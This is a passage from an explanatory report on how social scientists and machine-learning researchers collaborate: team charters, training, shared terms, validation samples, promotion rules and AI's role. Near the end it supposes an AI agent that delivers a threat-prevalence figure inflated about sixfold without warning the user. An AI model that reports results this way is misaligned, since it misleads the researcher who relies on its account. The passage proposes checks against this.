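| People trained in both fields | Weak | Follow-ups of graduates who chose such training |
| Early agreement on the quantity of interest | Fair, but indirect | Pooled studies of goal-setting in teams |
| Jointly labelled validation sample | Strong for the accuracy of the estimate | Statistical tests on labelled texts, not studies of teams |
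| A separate paper for each field | Weak | Publication records of individual scientists |
| Changed promotion rules | Weak | Evidence that existing rules discourage joint work |

### Plans, training and vocabulary

A written collaboration plan, often called a team charter, sets out who will do what, who will be an author and how the team will settle disputes. Most research on charters has studied students or teams outside science. According to the National Academies, these studies consistently link charters to better communication, more effort and more cohesion. In a study of nearly 1,900 teams, writing a charter at the start improved how teams worked together.

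Charters tend not to improve results by themselves. Teams that wrote them performed better when they also had the right expertise or a good strategy for the task, and they coped better with disruption. Cummings and Kiesler found that real scientific projects with a clear division of responsibility tended to have better outcomes, which adds some support.

A general template may leave out what a team from these two fields most needs to settle. One list that the committee reproduces has ten headings, including leadership, conflict, training and budget, but none for the research question. The team studying threats to senators would also need to agree on a date to stop changing the classifier and on which paper will report the finding on votes.

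There is less evidence that training in teamwork helps. In one study, researchers ran two half-day workshops for faculty members who had won money to develop interdisciplinary ideas. Afterwards, participants said they were more ready to collaborate, and they trusted one another more. But they were no clearer about their roles, goals or ways of working, the things a confused project most needs to clarify.

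A more careful study followed early-career scientists for up to 21 months after an "innovation lab", a workshop where people from different fields develop new projects. It compared them with scientists who had taken part in an institute's normal activities. People from the lab were more likely to say they intended to apply for grants, but their attitudes to collaboration and their research output differed little, if at all, from the comparison group's. The committee adds that some programmes measure success by counting participants' later grants and papers, while others don't measure it.

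Partners can build a shared vocabulary with little effort, and it can prevent confusion. To a statistician, "inference" means drawing conclusions about a population from a sample. To a machine-learning engineer, it usually means running a finished model on new inputs. A plan to "do the inference in March" could leave each partner waiting for the other. The committee suggests that team members teach one another their main terms and keep a joint glossary, but the evidence for this advice comes mostly from case studies. Mao and colleagues' interviews suggest that agreeing on how to raise a problem matters more than agreeing on every term at the start.

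### People who know both fields

Someone trained in both fields can notice when colleagues are using the same word differently, or when a technical choice has changed the question. The committee suggests that teams whose tasks cross disciplines may need such generalists.

The longest American effort to train researchers across disciplines was a National Science Foundation programme that ran from 1998 to 2013. It paid for doctoral students to take courses designed by faculty from several fields, work on team projects and learn from mentors outside their own discipline. The students' dissertations tended to draw on more disciplines, and graduates said years later that they still used what they had learned.

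This is reasonable evidence that training can produce people who work across fields. It is weaker evidence that their projects succeed, because students who apply to such a programme probably already want to work across fields. These people also face the career risks described earlier, so a project that depends on one of them may lose that person early.

Training partners together may be easier than training one person to be an expert in both fields. A programme at the National Institutes of Health pairs doctoral students from different disciplines and colleges under shared mentors. Both students and mentors have since collaborated more, and two-thirds of the students planned to continue, though that doesn't show that they did.

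### Agreeing on the question and checking the answer

Early agreement on the quantity of interest means writing down exactly which number the study will estimate. Suppose the team wants to know whether threats to senators rise after a controversial vote. In the week before the vote, senators receive 10,000 posts, including 100 threats. In the week after, they receive 20,000, including 150 threats. The number of threats has risen by half, but the share of posts that are threats has fallen from 1% to 0.75%. If the partners haven't chosen between the two measures, they can draw opposite conclusions from the same correct data.

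There is fairly good indirect evidence for settling goals and roles early. A 2009 meta-analysis compared four kinds of team building: setting goals, clarifying roles, improving relationships and solving problems. All four helped, and the first two helped most. Teams in a hurry often skip planning, so a domain researcher's doubts about the research question may never come up.

Mao and colleagues report that several teams preferred the question they reached later, which is a reason not to treat the agreement as final. A sensible compromise is to date the agreement and record any change and the reason for it. The team can then tell whether a result came from a question it chose in advance or one that the data suggested.

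A jointly labelled validation sample is a random set of items that both partners have labelled and nobody uses for training. It has the best support of the eight remedies. The tests described earlier show that a few hundred careful labels can often reveal and correct the errors of a classifier or language model. But those tests compared statistical methods, so they don't show whether labelling together makes collaborators work better.

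Labelling a shared sample at the start could plausibly help a joint project succeed, because it makes the partners apply their definitions to real cases. Suppose both of them label the same 400 posts, and the political scientist counts 40 threats while the computer scientist counts 24. They would report that threats make up 10% and 6% of the posts, with no classifier involved. This disagreement is much easier to deal with if they discover it in the first week than if they discover it after a journal's reviewers ask what the category means. The sample has to be random, so the team can't reuse a training set that it has filled with extra threats.

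### Papers and promotion

Separate papers let each partner write for readers who value that partner's contribution. Leahey and colleagues found that scientists who published in several fields, but kept each paper within one field, were more productive than others. This may be because energetic people publish more of every kind of paper, and the study did not measure whether the papers were better. Separate papers might also both fail to fully justify the estimate, so a joint validation sample that both describe in full would be a useful safeguard.

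Both committees wanted universities to change their promotion rules. Under the 2025 recommendations, departments would credit different authorship roles and articles in interdisciplinary or non-traditional journals. Some institutions have begun to revise their rules, though the National Academies committee says much more change is needed.

Several studies suggest that working across fields can make it harder for researchers to publish, win grants or sustain a career, but the 2025 committee found limited research on which institutional supports work best. New rules may also do little if the committees applying them don't know how to judge unfamiliar journals. A university could study the effect of new rules by comparing departments before and after the change with similar departments that kept the old rules. The most likely benefit is that more people would be willing to start joint projects,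 but those projects wouldn't necessarily be more likely to succeed.

### Can AI replace the methods partner?

Social scientists who can get working code by describing an analysis in plain English may wonder whether they still need a machine-learning researcher. The National Academies committee considered this question only briefly. It thought that generative AI could draft reports and write basic data-analysis code, and that researchers might eventually regard it as a teammate, but that people would still need to check for bias and invented content. It also called for more research on how such tools affect teams. AI agents can now go well beyond basic code and often complete long programming tasks by themselves.

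In Kross and Guo's account of how data scientists work with clients, the clients called the cleaning and analysis "magic". AI tools can take over much of that work. They can also help to frame the problem, but somebody still has to know how the client will use the answer. A social scientist who needs only a simple description of a familiar data set may already be able to produce it without a collaborator.

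Checking the result is harder to delegate. Suppose she asks an AI agent to build a threat detector and report how common threats are. The code may run without errors but report only the share of posts it flagged, which overstated threats nearly sixfold in the earlier example. A good agent might warn her about this. If it doesn't, she may not find the problem by reading the code, because the code does exactly what she asked.

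She can check the analysis in two ways without reading code. She can compare the estimate with a random sample that people have labelled. She can also have the agent run the whole analysis on invented data with a known answer, such as exactly 1% threats, and see whether it recovers that answer. Part of a methods partner's contribution is knowing which tests to run and which mistakes they would miss.

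When analyses are easier to run, it is also easier to run too many. If there is no real effect and each of 20 independent analyses has a 5% chance of producing a significant result, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A methods partner who needs a week for each analysis unintentionally limits how many are run. When an agent can run all 20 in an afternoon, it matters more that the researcher chooses the analysis in advance and reports every version she tries.

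This reasoning suggests that AI reduces the need for help with programming more than for help with design and checking. How far that is true in practice depends on how good the tools become at flagging poor requests. AI could also make it easier to leave social scientists out. Teams of computer scientists and engineers were already writing most of the ethical and social discussion in AI papers, and they can now ask an AI system to summarise the sociology of a topic.

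AI may also help researchers find a partner. Feng, Shao and colleagues studied proposals from scientists who needed technical help and interviewed six researchers about how they look for collaborators. People described their needs in the language of their own field, so experts who could have helped didn't recognise the problem as one in their field. A biologist might write about the complicated shapes of cells when the underlying task was to divide an image into regions.

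*DeepConnect* (Feng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn a research goal into up to five technical tasks, then finds researchers whose papers match them. It shows where the two fields' terms differ and lets the user rehearse a first conversation based on the other person's publications. In a study with 12 researchers, users became more confident about talking to people in other fields. The scientists who shaped the design came from fields such as biology, chemistry and physics, so it is unclear how well the system would translate a sociologist's question.

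Confidence before a first meeting is also weak evidence that a project will be finished. But given Cummings and Kiesler's results, it was sensible for Feng and colleagues to search only within one university, where they reasoned that partners would face fewer administrative obstacles and less distance.
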